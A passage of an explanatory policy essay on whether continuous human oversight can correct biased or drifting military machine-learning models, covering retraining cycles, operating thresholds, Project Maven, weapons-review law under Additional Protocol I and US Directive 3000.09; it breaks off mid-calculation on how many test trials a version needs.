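# Continuous Human Oversight of Military AI That Learns: Can It Correct Biased or Erroneous Models?

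## How military AI learns and where people can intervene

Many military AI systems learn their task from examples rather than from rules written by hand. To build a system that recognizes tanks, developers collect thousands of pictures, people label them, and a training procedure fits a statistical model to the labels. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles in drone video, detect mines in sonar images and separate real threats from false alarms on radar. The models make mistakes, sometimes in ways their makers did not foresee. A common response in military policy is continuous human oversight, in which people watch the system while it works, adjust it and correct it. How much they can correct depends on how the system learns and which part of it they can access.

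In a hypothetical case, a drone's model draws a box around each vehicle it classifies as military and gives the box a score between 0 and 1. It works well for months. Then the front moves into a farming district where hauliers drive a type of canvas-covered flat-bed truck that hardly appeared in the training pictures, and the model begins to box these civilian trucks as army transports. Fielded products also have to distinguish civilian from military vehicles. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from a Washington think tank, describes ZIR, a Ukrainian kit for strike drones that lists civilian cars, minivans and trucks among its recognisable target types, alongside tanks and artillery.

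If the drone only shows the boxes it draws around objects to a person who then decides what to do, it is a decision-support system. The same model would make the same error on an attack drone that dives at whatever it boxes, but that drone is an autonomous weapon, meaning that once someone has activated it, it can select and attack targets without further human action.

### Offline training, retraining and in situ learning

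The model is a long calculation. Call the picture x and the model's internal numbers w; these are the weights, and there may be millions of them. The calculation produces a score, s = f(x, w), and the drone draws a box when s reaches a threshold, say 0.80. During training, software compares each score with the label a person gave the picture, measures the error, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it:

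new w = old w − (step size × gradient of the error)

The gradient records how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. After enough steps the scores mostly agree with the labels.

In offline training, these steps end before the system enters use, so the drone learns nothing from the missions it flies. In retraining, developers gather new pictures, label the canvas-covered trucks as civilian, run the procedure again and install the result as a new version. With in situ learning, the system keeps changing while it operates. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, gives the clearest case as reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries different actions in its working environment and uses the results to tune itself, so that training and use become one phase.

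Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about retraining. The closest real parallel to the truck is the US Navy's mine-hunting underwater drones. Beck and Plumb (2025), in *DIU and CDAO*, writing as heads of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, report that the drones produced false positives after moving from one area to another. Developers call this distribution shift, meaning that the data in use no longer resemble the training data. Retraining the model to fix the problem took six months, partly because staff had to fly hard drives between secure networks. In an exercise, commercial tools cut that time to a few days. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, reports that the Navy later awarded the software company Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million for software that lets it monitor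 detection models in the field, identify failures and push out corrections. Domino also cites a cut from six months to days. Both the Pentagon and the company have a stake in that figure, and an exercise is less demanding than operating in a real minefield.

Ukraine retrains its models less formally. According to CSIS, its engineers favour small models that they can update quickly, and they frequently retrain target-recognition models on new operational data as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. The team behind Zvook, a network of acoustic sensors that listens for aircraft and drones, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone type, then upgrades all the sensors remotely. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article by West, Keene and colleagues in the Australian Army's journal, describes how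 soldiers and remote volunteers retrained the recognition software on Ukrainian drones within days in 2022, after Russian camouflage had confused it.

Manufacturers' language can blur the line between in situ learning and retraining. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026) describes retraining, although it opens by stating that Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, learns from every mission, which sounds like in situ learning. Mission data go from the ship to a company centre, where specialists analyse them, and the results update the system's "weights" files. The company says this now takes hours, where the manual process took weeks. The Navy and the company want to move the processing aboard ship and bring updates close to real time. If they succeed, and if no one outside the ship checks each update, the process will differ little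 from in situ learning.

As far as the public record shows, true in situ learning is still at the research stage. West and colleagues consider adaptation in the middle of an engagement "unrealistic with current technology" and plan for changes between engagements. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026), by a team largely from the company Skylark Labs, describes a more recent attempt, a robot controller that keeps its main network frozen and adds to a separate memory. When the robot succeeds at something slightly outside its practised range, it stores that success without an operator labelling or selecting it. Across tests on five kinds of machine, including a walking robot and an off-road vehicle, average success per skill rose from 74.0 to 87.9 per cent. So a system can learn in the field without any change to its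 weights. However, the design stores verified successes, and the paper leaves the correction of detected field failures, which the truck example requires, outside its scope.

### Two meanings of "adjusting parameters"

Policy documents often promise that people will be able to adjust a system's parameters, but the word has two meanings that give people very different powers. Hua describes a machine that hones its own parameters, meaning its weights. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, uses "weapon parameters" for things such as the type of target. Puscas treats these as one practical means of control, alongside limits on where the weapon may operate and supervision during use.

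A person cannot usefully edit a model's weights by hand, because no single number among the millions stands for "canvas cover". People change the weights only indirectly, through data, labels and another round of training, but they directly control operating settings such as the confidence threshold, the permitted area, a time window and a list of target types. West and colleagues give the example of a unit that raises detection sensitivity during a period of higher risk.

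Changing settings works quickly, but the model still confuses civilian trucks with military vehicles. Suppose the canvas-covered truck scores 0.91 and a camouflaged troop carrier scores 0.86. If an operator raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, the system stops flagging both. No threshold can keep the carrier and drop the truck, because the truck scores higher. Excluding the farming district would protect the hauliers there, but the system would also miss all military targets in the district, and the same trucks would still be at risk elsewhere.

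### The points of intervention

| Point | Who acts | How fast | What they can see | What the act can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | Developers, data specialists and labellers, often at a company | Days to weeks; about a week of collection for a new drone sound, according to CSIS | Stored pictures, labels and error rates, seldom the scene itself | What the next version learns; nothing in the version now flying |
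| Release of a version | Testers, legal reviewers and whoever approves installation | Hours to months, depending on the system and the checks | Test results for the whole model, split by vehicle type if someone measured them that way | The weights on every drone that receives the version |
| Operating settings | Commanders and operators, within limits the designers allow | Minutes, usually before or between missions | The mission, the map and recent false alarms | Which scores count, and where, when and against what the system may act |
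| A single output | The operator on duty | Seconds to minutes | One picture, one box and a score, with any other intelligence to hand | This one recommendation or attack |

Training oversight (the first two rows of the table) is human control over data, labels, goals, testing and release. Decision oversight (the last row) is human control over single outputs through approval, veto or abort. Operating settings lie between the two because a person on the mission chooses them, but they govern many outputs at once.

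The people in these rows may never meet. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that Kyiv will let its allies train drone AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. A developer in another country may then decide, in effect, what counts as a truck for an operator near Kharkiv. The operator may have little ability to correct the model. West and colleagues note that a tactical team in the Australian forces that finds a fault in a model typically cannot modify the system without triggering several stages of certification.

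When a box appears around a canvas-covered truck and the operator recognises the truck as civilian and rejects the box, the veto protects the driver. But it acts only on the finished output and leaves w unchanged. If the drone passes the truck again in the same light, f(x, w) will give 0.91 again. The same will happen on every other drone with that version, including those whose operators are less attentive. For the veto to change the model, somebody has to save the picture, label it correctly, send it with its label to the developers, retrain the model, then test and install the new version. A system that learned in the field could shorten this process, but only if its designers had made it learn from operators' rejections.

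### Kinds of error

The usefulness of a veto or a new label depends on the kind of error. Some errors are close to random. For example, glare on the lens may cause the model to draw a box around a tractor in one frame but not the next. A watchful operator is a good safeguard against such errors, but retraining helps little because they follow no pattern that the model could learn from new labels.

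Bias against a group is systematic. Suppose the drone passes 1,000 civilian trucks and wrongly boxes 20, an error rate of 2 per cent that might look acceptable in a test report. If 100 of the trucks have canvas covers and 15 of the false boxes fall on them, the error rate is 15 per cent for canvas-covered trucks and about 0.6 per cent for the rest. If one farming community drives most of the canvas-covered trucks, that community bears most of the danger, even though nobody entered its identity into the data. An operator who sees one box at a time may not notice the pattern. It appears only when someone counts errors by type of truck, which is a task for training oversight.

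Drift sets in when conditions change and the model is not updated. For example, hauliers may buy new trucks, snow may cover the fields, or the enemy may alter its vehicles on purpose. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, an article by two US Army lawyers, discusses a scenario in which an adversary puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors stop recognising them as tanks. This is the reverse of the truck error, because the model misses a real target. Suddenly moving a model to a new environment can cause similar errors. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. It also warns that models which advise commanders may drift in ways operators cannot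 detect.

Outdated input data can lead a model that works correctly to make a wrong recommendation. Suppose the drone correctly identified an army transport in a yard last Tuesday. The army has since left and a haulage company has moved in, but a decision-support system still lists the yard as a military site. Retraining the vehicle model would not help, because it made no mistake. Someone has to update the record or notice how old it is.

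### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe decision oversight by where a person is relative to a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks without anyone approving its attacks or watching to stop them.

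These labels are imprecise. The British training card *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, produced with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, gives the example of AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires, then the missile switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and steers into it. Whether the pilot is in the loop depends on whether "the loop" means the decision to launch or the final guidance. Some Ukrainian attack drones work similarly. With the VGI-9 targeting system, according to CSIS, the pilot confirms a target and locks on, and the drone flies the last stretch itself. The pilot can still make small corrections if the radio link holds. Someone who notices the canvas cover just after lock-on may therefore be unable to stop the attack.

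Putting a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee a real check, because people tend to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Experimenters have studied this tendency, called automation bias, at length. The loop terms also describe only the moment of attack, not who labelled the trucks or who approved the version on the drone.

### Two legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires fighters to distinguish civilians from military targets. Some states and campaigners want it to also require meaningful human control, a contested standard under which people must have real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. Two articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, are already relevant to systems that learn.

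Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Because this duty belongs to the state and concerns future use, it fits most naturally with the release of a version. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its own policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, as the Lieber Institute article explains. The article leaves open when a retrained model counts as modified enough to need a new review.

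Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. These duties apply to each attack, however thorough the earlier review was. If a commander has heard that the model draws boxes around canvas-covered trucks and still sends the attack drone into the farming district with the same version and settings, the commander will have to explain why no further check was feasible.

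## The case for continuous supervision of a learning weapon

Commanders already send out subordinates whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. A new soldier's training never quite matches the first posting, so the soldier makes mistakes and improves under supervision. The law expects the commander to supervise and to step in when something is going wrong, but not to foresee every mistake. Supporters of continuous supervision want to treat weapons that learn in much the same way. They accept that nobody can predict everything such a system will do. They argue that people control the system if they watch what it does, can stop or change it at any point, and use what they find to correct it for as long as it stays in service.

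The law of armed conflict gives some support to continuous supervision. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets duties for each attack, but it also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. No treaty defines the phrase, as Hua points out, but the Tallinn Manual, a restatement by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, offers some guidance. It interprets constant care as a duty to stay sensitive to the effects of one's activities throughout an operation, including planning, and advises planners to keep technical experts at hand where feasible. A single check before launch fits poorly with such a continuing duty. But Hua finds it unclear whether constant care requires any minimum of human control, so the phrase alone does not settle how much supervision is enough.

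### Dynamic diligence

In 2017 the law professor Peter Margulies proposed a standard for autonomous weapons called "dynamic diligence". According to Hua, Margulies first framed it as a form of superior responsibility, with the weapon treated as the subordinate. Under that doctrine, commanders are responsible for crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing.

Suppose the attack drone that mistakes canvas-covered civilian trucks for army transports learns while deployed. Under Margulies's standard, it must be able to request human review before it attacks in riskier settings, such as an urban area with civilians. Somebody has to define those settings. The designers could tie the request to a place, so that every box inside the farming district goes to an operator. Tying it to the model's confidence would not protect the hauliers, because the model labels a canvas-covered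 truck an army transport with a confidence of 0.91, too high to trigger a request.

People must also be able to override the weapon's machine learning at any time. This could mean cancelling an attack, stopping further learning or restoring the last approved weights. If the drone has spent a week learning to treat canvas covers as a sign of an army transport, cancelling one attack doesn't change what it has learned. Restoring the weights from before that week removes the association, along with anything useful the drone has learned since.

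People must be able to intervene even if they never do, but Margulies would not require actual intervention if the weapon could do the job as well as a person or better. One reason is that international humanitarian law requires only feasible precautions, and waiting for approval may defeat the purpose of an attack when the weapon must react faster than a person can. Margulies also doubts that human involvement always helps, because anger, fear and errors of judgement can make targeting worse. Margulies therefore considers it an empirical question whether human input protects or endangers civilians.

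This standard is more permissive than a rule that a person must approve every attack, and its supporters can present that as a strength. An operator who reviews only the boxes near villages can spend longer on each than one who must approve every box along the front. But the weapon attacks without approval wherever its designers or commanders judged the risk to be low. They may have judged wrongly, or the district may have changed since, so somebody has to keep checking whether the risk is still low.

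### Runtime verification

In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Rossi propose a procedure for that checking. Reviewers first certify the system for a limited set of scenarios, acknowledging that their tests were incomplete and that the system may meet situations nobody intended. While the system is in use, its developers continuously monitor its performance and report to regulators, who can re-evaluate it. If it has departed from its specifications, the developers correct it. Vestner and Rossi expect this to let states accept that a learning system is unpredictable without accepting that it may break the law. They also expect commanders to keep a means of control, without which, they argue, no commander would trust the system with critical functions.

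Runtime verification compares a system's behaviour with fixed rules, so its usefulness depends on how those rules are written. Software can check some rules almost instantly from the drone's own records alone, such as requirements to stay inside the approved area and stop at a set hour. A rule about mistakes is harder to write. Suppose the certificate allows false boxes on at most 3 per cent of civilian trucks. The drone from the earlier example would pass because its overall rate is 2 per cent, even though its rate for canvas-covered trucks is 15 per cent. The monitor would catch the problem if reviewers had set the limit separately for each type of truck.

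It could do so, however, only if somebody identified which boxes were false. An operator who rejects boxes provides that information as part of the job, but when an attack drone dives at a truck, people have to investigate afterwards to find out what it hit.

Vestner and Rossi also argue that the legal and technical assessments merge into one, because the law has to be turned into technical specifications that a machine can follow. The 3 per cent limit, for example, sets how much danger to hauliers the state will accept, so an engineer should not choose it alone, even though it looks like an engineering tolerance.

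When a model changes every few days, it is unclear how often lawyers must review it. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), which Vestner wrote with Nicolò Borgesano, borrows a test from cyber weapons, under which a significant change triggers a new legal review but a minor change that leaves operational effects alone does not. The article also recommends Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools alongside the planning of an operation, which should suit fast-changing software better than a separate procedure at a ministry. It acknowledges that significant changes are hard to distinguish from minor ones, and lawyers disagree about how far the treaty duty extends after deployment.

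### Changing the system and confirming the change

Once monitoring has found a fault, someone has to fix it and check that the fix worked. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) make this a design requirement, which they call interactivity. Users must be able to explore how the system behaves, adjust it, and confirm that it now behaves more correctly. The system should also show which sources it learned a behaviour from and indicate when its confidence is low.

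With such a design, an operator who notices the false boxes could call up the training pictures behind them and find that nearly every canvas-covered vehicle shown was military. The operator would send in labelled pictures of civilian trucks. After retraining, the new version would run on last week's video, and the operator would check that the boxes around civilian trucks had disappeared and those around troop carriers remained. Without this replay, the operator would know that an update had been installed but not whether it had fixed the error.

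Crews of the Aegis combat system already do something similar with operating settings. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the coming mission and prepares packages that govern how the system behaves in its semi-automated and fully automated modes. The captain can then activate them. People who know the mission thus set limits on a fast, powerful weapon and can change them for the next mission. The packages do not rewrite a learned model, though. Feldman and colleagues noted that the best models of 2019 trained for days on massive datasets, too slowly for the rapid updates that working with a person requires. People can speed up reinforcement learning by guiding it, because they often recognise wrong behaviour long before the machine detects it.

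The same paper imagines partnerships in which people concentrate on assessing an opponent before the fight while the machine handles fast-moving combat. It does not expect this division of labour to last. Unless a treaty intervenes, it expects each success to push people further from the decision, until a supervisor becomes a "killswitch operator". It therefore asks designers to work against the trend it expects.

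### Project Maven's first models

The best practical example of this view is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that the project's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, always maintained that AI would improve only if troops used it in war while it was still unreliable. On this view, supervised use catches a system's errors and is also how the system becomes reliable.

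Allen (2017) describes how the team gave analysts unfinished versions and changed its approach when they objected. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets. In early December 2017, about six months after receiving funding, the team gave the first models to analysts supporting drone missions against Islamic State.

The models soon faced the same kind of distribution shift that later affected the Navy's mine-hunting drones. They had learned from thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that some of the training video lacked. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that a few days into the trial the software correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects such as people, cars and types of building. The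 team refined the model six times in about eight days, and the figure rose to about 80 per cent. If those figures are right, the error rate fell by half, from about 40 per cent to about 20.

Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, explained the procedure at a conference in May 2018 (C4ISRNET, *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project*, 2018). When the software mistook a palm tree for a person, the analyst could press a button labelled "train AI", which saved the video frames just before and after the error. Staff, some of them airmen waiting for their security clearances, relabelled the frames outside the theatre. The developer then retrained the model, and the team sent the new version back to the field. Floyd said the cycle took about a day, sometimes less.

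Analysts could also adjust the confidence threshold with a slider. One might view only detections of 80 per cent or higher, while another might go down to 20 per cent to catch things a person would normally miss. The slider changed only which detections were shown, while the button led to new model weights. Maven thereby combined oversight of decisions with oversight of training, since the person who saw a mistake also supplied the material for correcting it.

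Public accounts of the first deployment differ on its location and the number of days involved. Floyd placed it in Africa Command and described six retrainings in five days, whereas the 2017 report places it in the Middle East and gives about eight days. Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s Project Maven AI Program Already Deploying Capabilities, Looking to Expand* quotes Floyd giving the same count, qualified with "I think", and dates the next round of models to March and April 2018. All three accounts give six retrainings, so that number is better supported than the location or the number of days.

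The users were less impressed than the officials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's full history of the project, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found some uses for it, and during one live raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

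The Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* puts Maven's early accuracy at around 50 per cent and calls the first attempts to retrain models at remote bases "fraught with shortcomings". The software fitted badly into existing systems, and at any moment fifty or more hard drives were in transit around the world between units, labellers and developers. General Richard Clarke, who co-wrote the article, was then head of US Special Operations Command, Maven's main early partner, and had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

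The figures may not measure the same thing. A model can correctly identify a larger share of objects while many of its detections are still false alarms, and none of these accounts breaks the errors down by type of object. Maven is therefore good evidence that a team can notice when a model does not suit a new region and field new versions within days, but weaker evidence of how much those versions improved.

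Maven's early mistakes also did little harm. According to Allen, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a problem where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. An analyst who saw a palm tree labelled as a person lost a few seconds. Maven later became a targeting tool, which made errors more serious. If an autonomous weapon had to improve in the way Cukor described, its early mistakes would harm people in the area where it was used.

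### Why a fixed model also needs supervision

A cautious force might prefer to freeze the model on release because this makes the system easier to test and removes the uncertainty of learning in the field. But Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, warns that a frozen model adapts poorly to new circumstances and to opponents who adapt. Similarly, spam filters have to keep learning because spammers keep changing their methods.

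An opponent has the easier task because an attack needs only one weakness, while the defender has to know of a weakness before fixing it. Some weaknesses would not occur to a person. Kwik cites an experiment in which researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a tabby cat. Image classifiers labelled it an elephant, while people still saw the shape of a cat. Camouflage that changes a vehicle's surface but not its outline might exploit the same reliance on texture.

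Models built on publicly available ones are even easier for an enemy to fool, because the enemy can download the original and study it. Feldman and colleagues note that adapting such a model to military images changes only a small part of the network, so the original's weaknesses are likely to remain. They recommend that forces use several different models for the same task and regularly modify or rebuild them. Camouflage that fools a frozen model will keep working until someone replaces the model.

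Even if neither the model nor the enemy changes, people can discover something new about the model. Kwik imagines autonomous drones that kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern in the region's traditional clothing, seen from a particular angle, triggers an error. The fault was there from the start, but tests that included local dress had missed it. Requiring a new review whenever a weapon changes would not help, because the weapon has not changed. Kwik therefore wants reviewers to treat every approval as provisional, keep reviewing after deployment, and collect field data without waiting for complaints.

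In this scenario, supervision can protect people before anyone understands the fault. A platoon commander who hears of one wrongful death may put it down to an isolated malfunction. Kwik argues that if several platoons pool their reports, they can see that the drones keep failing on the local population and intervene before the month is out. Commanders could, for example, stop using the drones in that area while engineers search the logs for the cause. Formally changing the legal approval would probably take longer than the operation.

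### What the view has to assume

People have to be able to see the errors. Maven's analysts could, because the palm tree was on their screen. Errors are harder to see after an attack, and Kwik doubts that armed forces look closely enough. Citing research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on American practice, Kwik reports that forces put too few resources into collecting data after strikes and mostly assess whether a strike achieved its military objective. If nobody records the dead hauliers as civilians, the drone will appear to have performed better than it did.

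The view also depends on people having enough time and a working connection to the weapon. Feldman and colleagues expect future weapons to act so fast that people can analyse most of their lethal actions only in hindsight. Such analysis may prevent the second error, but it comes too late to prevent the first. Government Executive reported that Maven's director, General Jack Shanahan, wanted to move its models onto the drones, partly because forces might lose contact with the large computing centres in the United States. A drone that also loses contact with its operators cannot receive an override or a corrected model.

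Finally, corrections have to work. Maven's rise from 60 to 80 per cent is an overall figure, so it does not show whether the model stopped mistaking palm trees for people or became worse at something else. An enemy will also respond to what the model learns. Once the drone has learned to ignore canvas-covered trucks, the enemy has a good reason to cover its troop carriers with canvas.

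## The case for limiting learning and reviewing each version

Monitoring shows what a weapon has learned only after the weapon has begun to act on it. If the attack drone learns on Monday that a canvas cover means an army transport, and its developers review its records on Friday, it may attack hauliers for four days before anyone notices. Some lawyers and testers therefore want people to exercise control earlier by deciding what a weapon may learn and checking each version before it enters use. They would keep the operator's veto but not rely on it to make the weapon lawful.

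### Why a review after deployment can come too late

On a strict reading of Article 36, reviewers would have to predict every legally significant behaviour a learning weapon might develop. They would examine the learning procedure, anticipate what the weapon will encounter, predict how each encounter will change it, and judge whether the changed weapon would still comply with the law. This might be feasible for a weapon that learns only to correct its aim for wind, but it is probably impossible for a drone that learns to recognise vehicles while an enemy tries to mislead it.

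This difficulty explains the appeal of runtime verification, which postpones the assessment of learned behaviour until operations are under way. But Article 36 covers the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a weapon, all of which come before its use. Hays Parks, long a leading Pentagon lawyer on the law of war, took the wording to mean that the duty is prospective. If reviewers examine a learned behaviour only after the weapon shows it, the weapon may already have attacked people in a way that nobody had reviewed.

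The article covers only new weapons, but states that are known to review weapons generally count a modified weapon as new if the change could matter legally. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position. Both had changes by engineers in mind. A change that the software makes to itself can be just as dangerous to people nearby, even if one could argue that a drone that has learned something is still the same drone.

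Repeated reviews can still satisfy the article if each one looks ahead. Reviewers then have to cover the weapon's present behaviour and also whatever it could reasonably learn before they return. Call the first set of behaviours B, the second R(T), where T is the time until the next review, and the set of lawful behaviours L. The condition is

B ∪ R(T) ⊆ L

Everything the weapon does now or could learn to do within T must be lawful. Reviewers can meet this condition by reviewing the weapon again sooner, which shortens T, or by having designers restrict its learning, which shrinks R(T).

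Suppose the designers ensure that the drone's score for any type of vehicle moves by at most 0.02 a day, and reviewers return every five days. A livestock lorry that scores 0.72 today could reach 0.82 by the next review, above the attack threshold of 0.80. The reviewers must consider every type of vehicle that now scores 0.70 or more, because the drone could be attacking it before they return. With daily reviews, they would only have to consider those that score 0.78 or more. But the designers can verify the cap only on pictures they have, so they cannot tell how far the score has moved for a truck that nobody has photographed.

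In situ learning multiplies the work of review. Each drone learns from its own flights, so a fleet of 200 gradually becomes 200 different weapons, and reviewers need access to all of them during a war. Boulanin and Verbruggen, then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, described research on systems that would report their own learning, so that users would know when a new legal review might be due. A useful report would have to describe changes in behaviour, such as which reference pictures the drone now classifies differently, because a lawyer could not interpret a list of altered weights.

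### Which changes need a new review

A drone that learned hourly could never fly if every change required a review, so lawyers who favour this approach distinguish between a weapon that gets better at a fixed task and one whose learning changes the legal risk. A gun that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target still has the same task, and the original review covers it if civilians are no worse off. But if the gun would destroy more targets by firing closer to civilians than the reviewers had assumed, the designers should prevent it from learning to do so. When learning changes the kind or degree of risk to civilians, a person has to decide whether the state is still taking all feasible precautions.

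The test has to concern risk, because a fixed goal offers little protection. The drone's goal could remain "attack army transports" throughout the week in which it learned to attack hauliers. Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose learning cuts the false boxes from 20 to 18 per 1,000 civilian trucks, but all 18 now fall on the 100 canvas-covered trucks, where 15 fell before. The error rate for those trucks has risen from 15 to 18 per cent, so the change calls for a new review.

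William Boothby, a British specialist in weapons law, would accept a weapon that learns to detect civilians and civilian objects more reliably, but not one that learns to loosen limits people have set to reflect the law of targeting. For cases in between, he wants tests to establish how the design limits the learning and whether every possible result would comply with the law.

Much of what a vehicle-classification model learns is likely to improve some classifications and worsen others. A training step that lowers the score of canvas-covered trucks from 0.91 to 0.40 might raise that of a livestock lorry from 0.72 to 0.83, since the same weights contribute to both scores. This would reduce the risk to the truck drivers but increase it for the lorry driver.

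### What American and British rules require after a change

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. For most autonomous weapons, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three officials must approve it before fielding. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the earlier ones and take it outside what the officials approved.

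Retraining a weapon therefore doesn't automatically require these officials to review it again. If developers add a few hundred pictures of canvas-covered civilian trucks to the training data, the weights change, but perhaps not "substantially", a term the directive does not define. Even a drone with frozen weights might need new approval before commanders send it into an environment the officials had not considered. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when one of the services or agencies asks.

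More changes require testing than require approval. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation oversees this work, and testers must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. Each new "operating state" also needs its own tests, which would cover a drone that gained a new mode of attack. But a retrained drone may search, track and dive as before while choosing different trucks, so the requirement to test any change matters more here.

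The directive also encourages rapid change by requiring officials to verify, before fielding, that tests have shown the system can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. They must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the input data and the way forces use the weapon. American policy thus calls for both supervision and review of changes. When military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

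A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected does not need the senior officials' approval, and the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. If the drone in the truck example carries no weapon and only shows boxes to an analyst, its developers can retrain it without any of these steps, even if another aircraft then fires a missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Even this wider definition would exclude software whose recommendations a person must approve, because it covers only systems that can attack without further intervention.

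These rules are under revision. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In *Winning by the Rules*, published on 23 September, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still described senior review before both development and fielding as the current procedure.

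Congress may make parts of that procedure law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill that a Senate committee completed in June would write the existing review process into statute and specify testing criteria. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the process by revising its own directive. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

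In Britain, the equivalent document is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, version 1.1 (13 November 2024) sets "appropriate human oversight" as the standard. Wider ministry doctrine refers to meaningful human control through human involvement suited to the context. Neither phrase specifies how much retraining should trigger a fresh assessment, and a reviewer needs that threshold when a model changes every week.

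### Who does the reviewing

Under US Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or expected effects, its legal opinion becomes invalid and a central office of Army lawyers must review the weapon again. Two Army lawyers writing for the Lieber Institute call this arrangement a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with the pace of change seen in Ukraine, where systems may need an update within hours. One of their proposals is a central review of the base system, with legal staff in the theatre of operations reviewing modifications.

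For the attack drone, central lawyers would review the airframe, warhead and permitted target types, and a lawyer nearer the front would review the version retrained on canvas-covered trucks. That lawyer would probably know more about the district and its hauliers, but would also serve the command that wanted the update, and might find it harder to reject the update.

Wood and Hamilton want review to begin earlier. They argue that if reviewers see a model only when it is ready to deploy, armed forces fall behind the technology, and developers who find a defect must rework every later version already built on it. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, where review could run alongside development. An adviser might notice before training starts that every canvas-covered vehicle in the data is military. However, companies could choose whether to ask for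 this advice, so it could help prepare for an independent review but not replace one.

An undated opinion article from AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, favours dropping a testing requirement as unsuited to machine learning. One of its reasons is that a person must still order any attack. On that argument, an operator looking at one box would have to compensate for tests that nobody had run on the model.

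The Pentagon already has trouble staffing its AI oversight. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions, GAO finds* that the office responsible since 2022 for overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The Arms Control Association adds that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for the operational test office by two-thirds. The Senate bill would make the test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt.

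### How many trials a version needs

More lawyers would not shorten the tests. Wood and Hamilton note that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. A calculation for the drone shows how large the gap can be.

Suppose testers want to show that the drone wrongly boxes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian trucks. Each trial is an encounter with a civilian truck, and a false box is a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The testers look for the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of such a clean run:

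(1 − p)^n = 0.05

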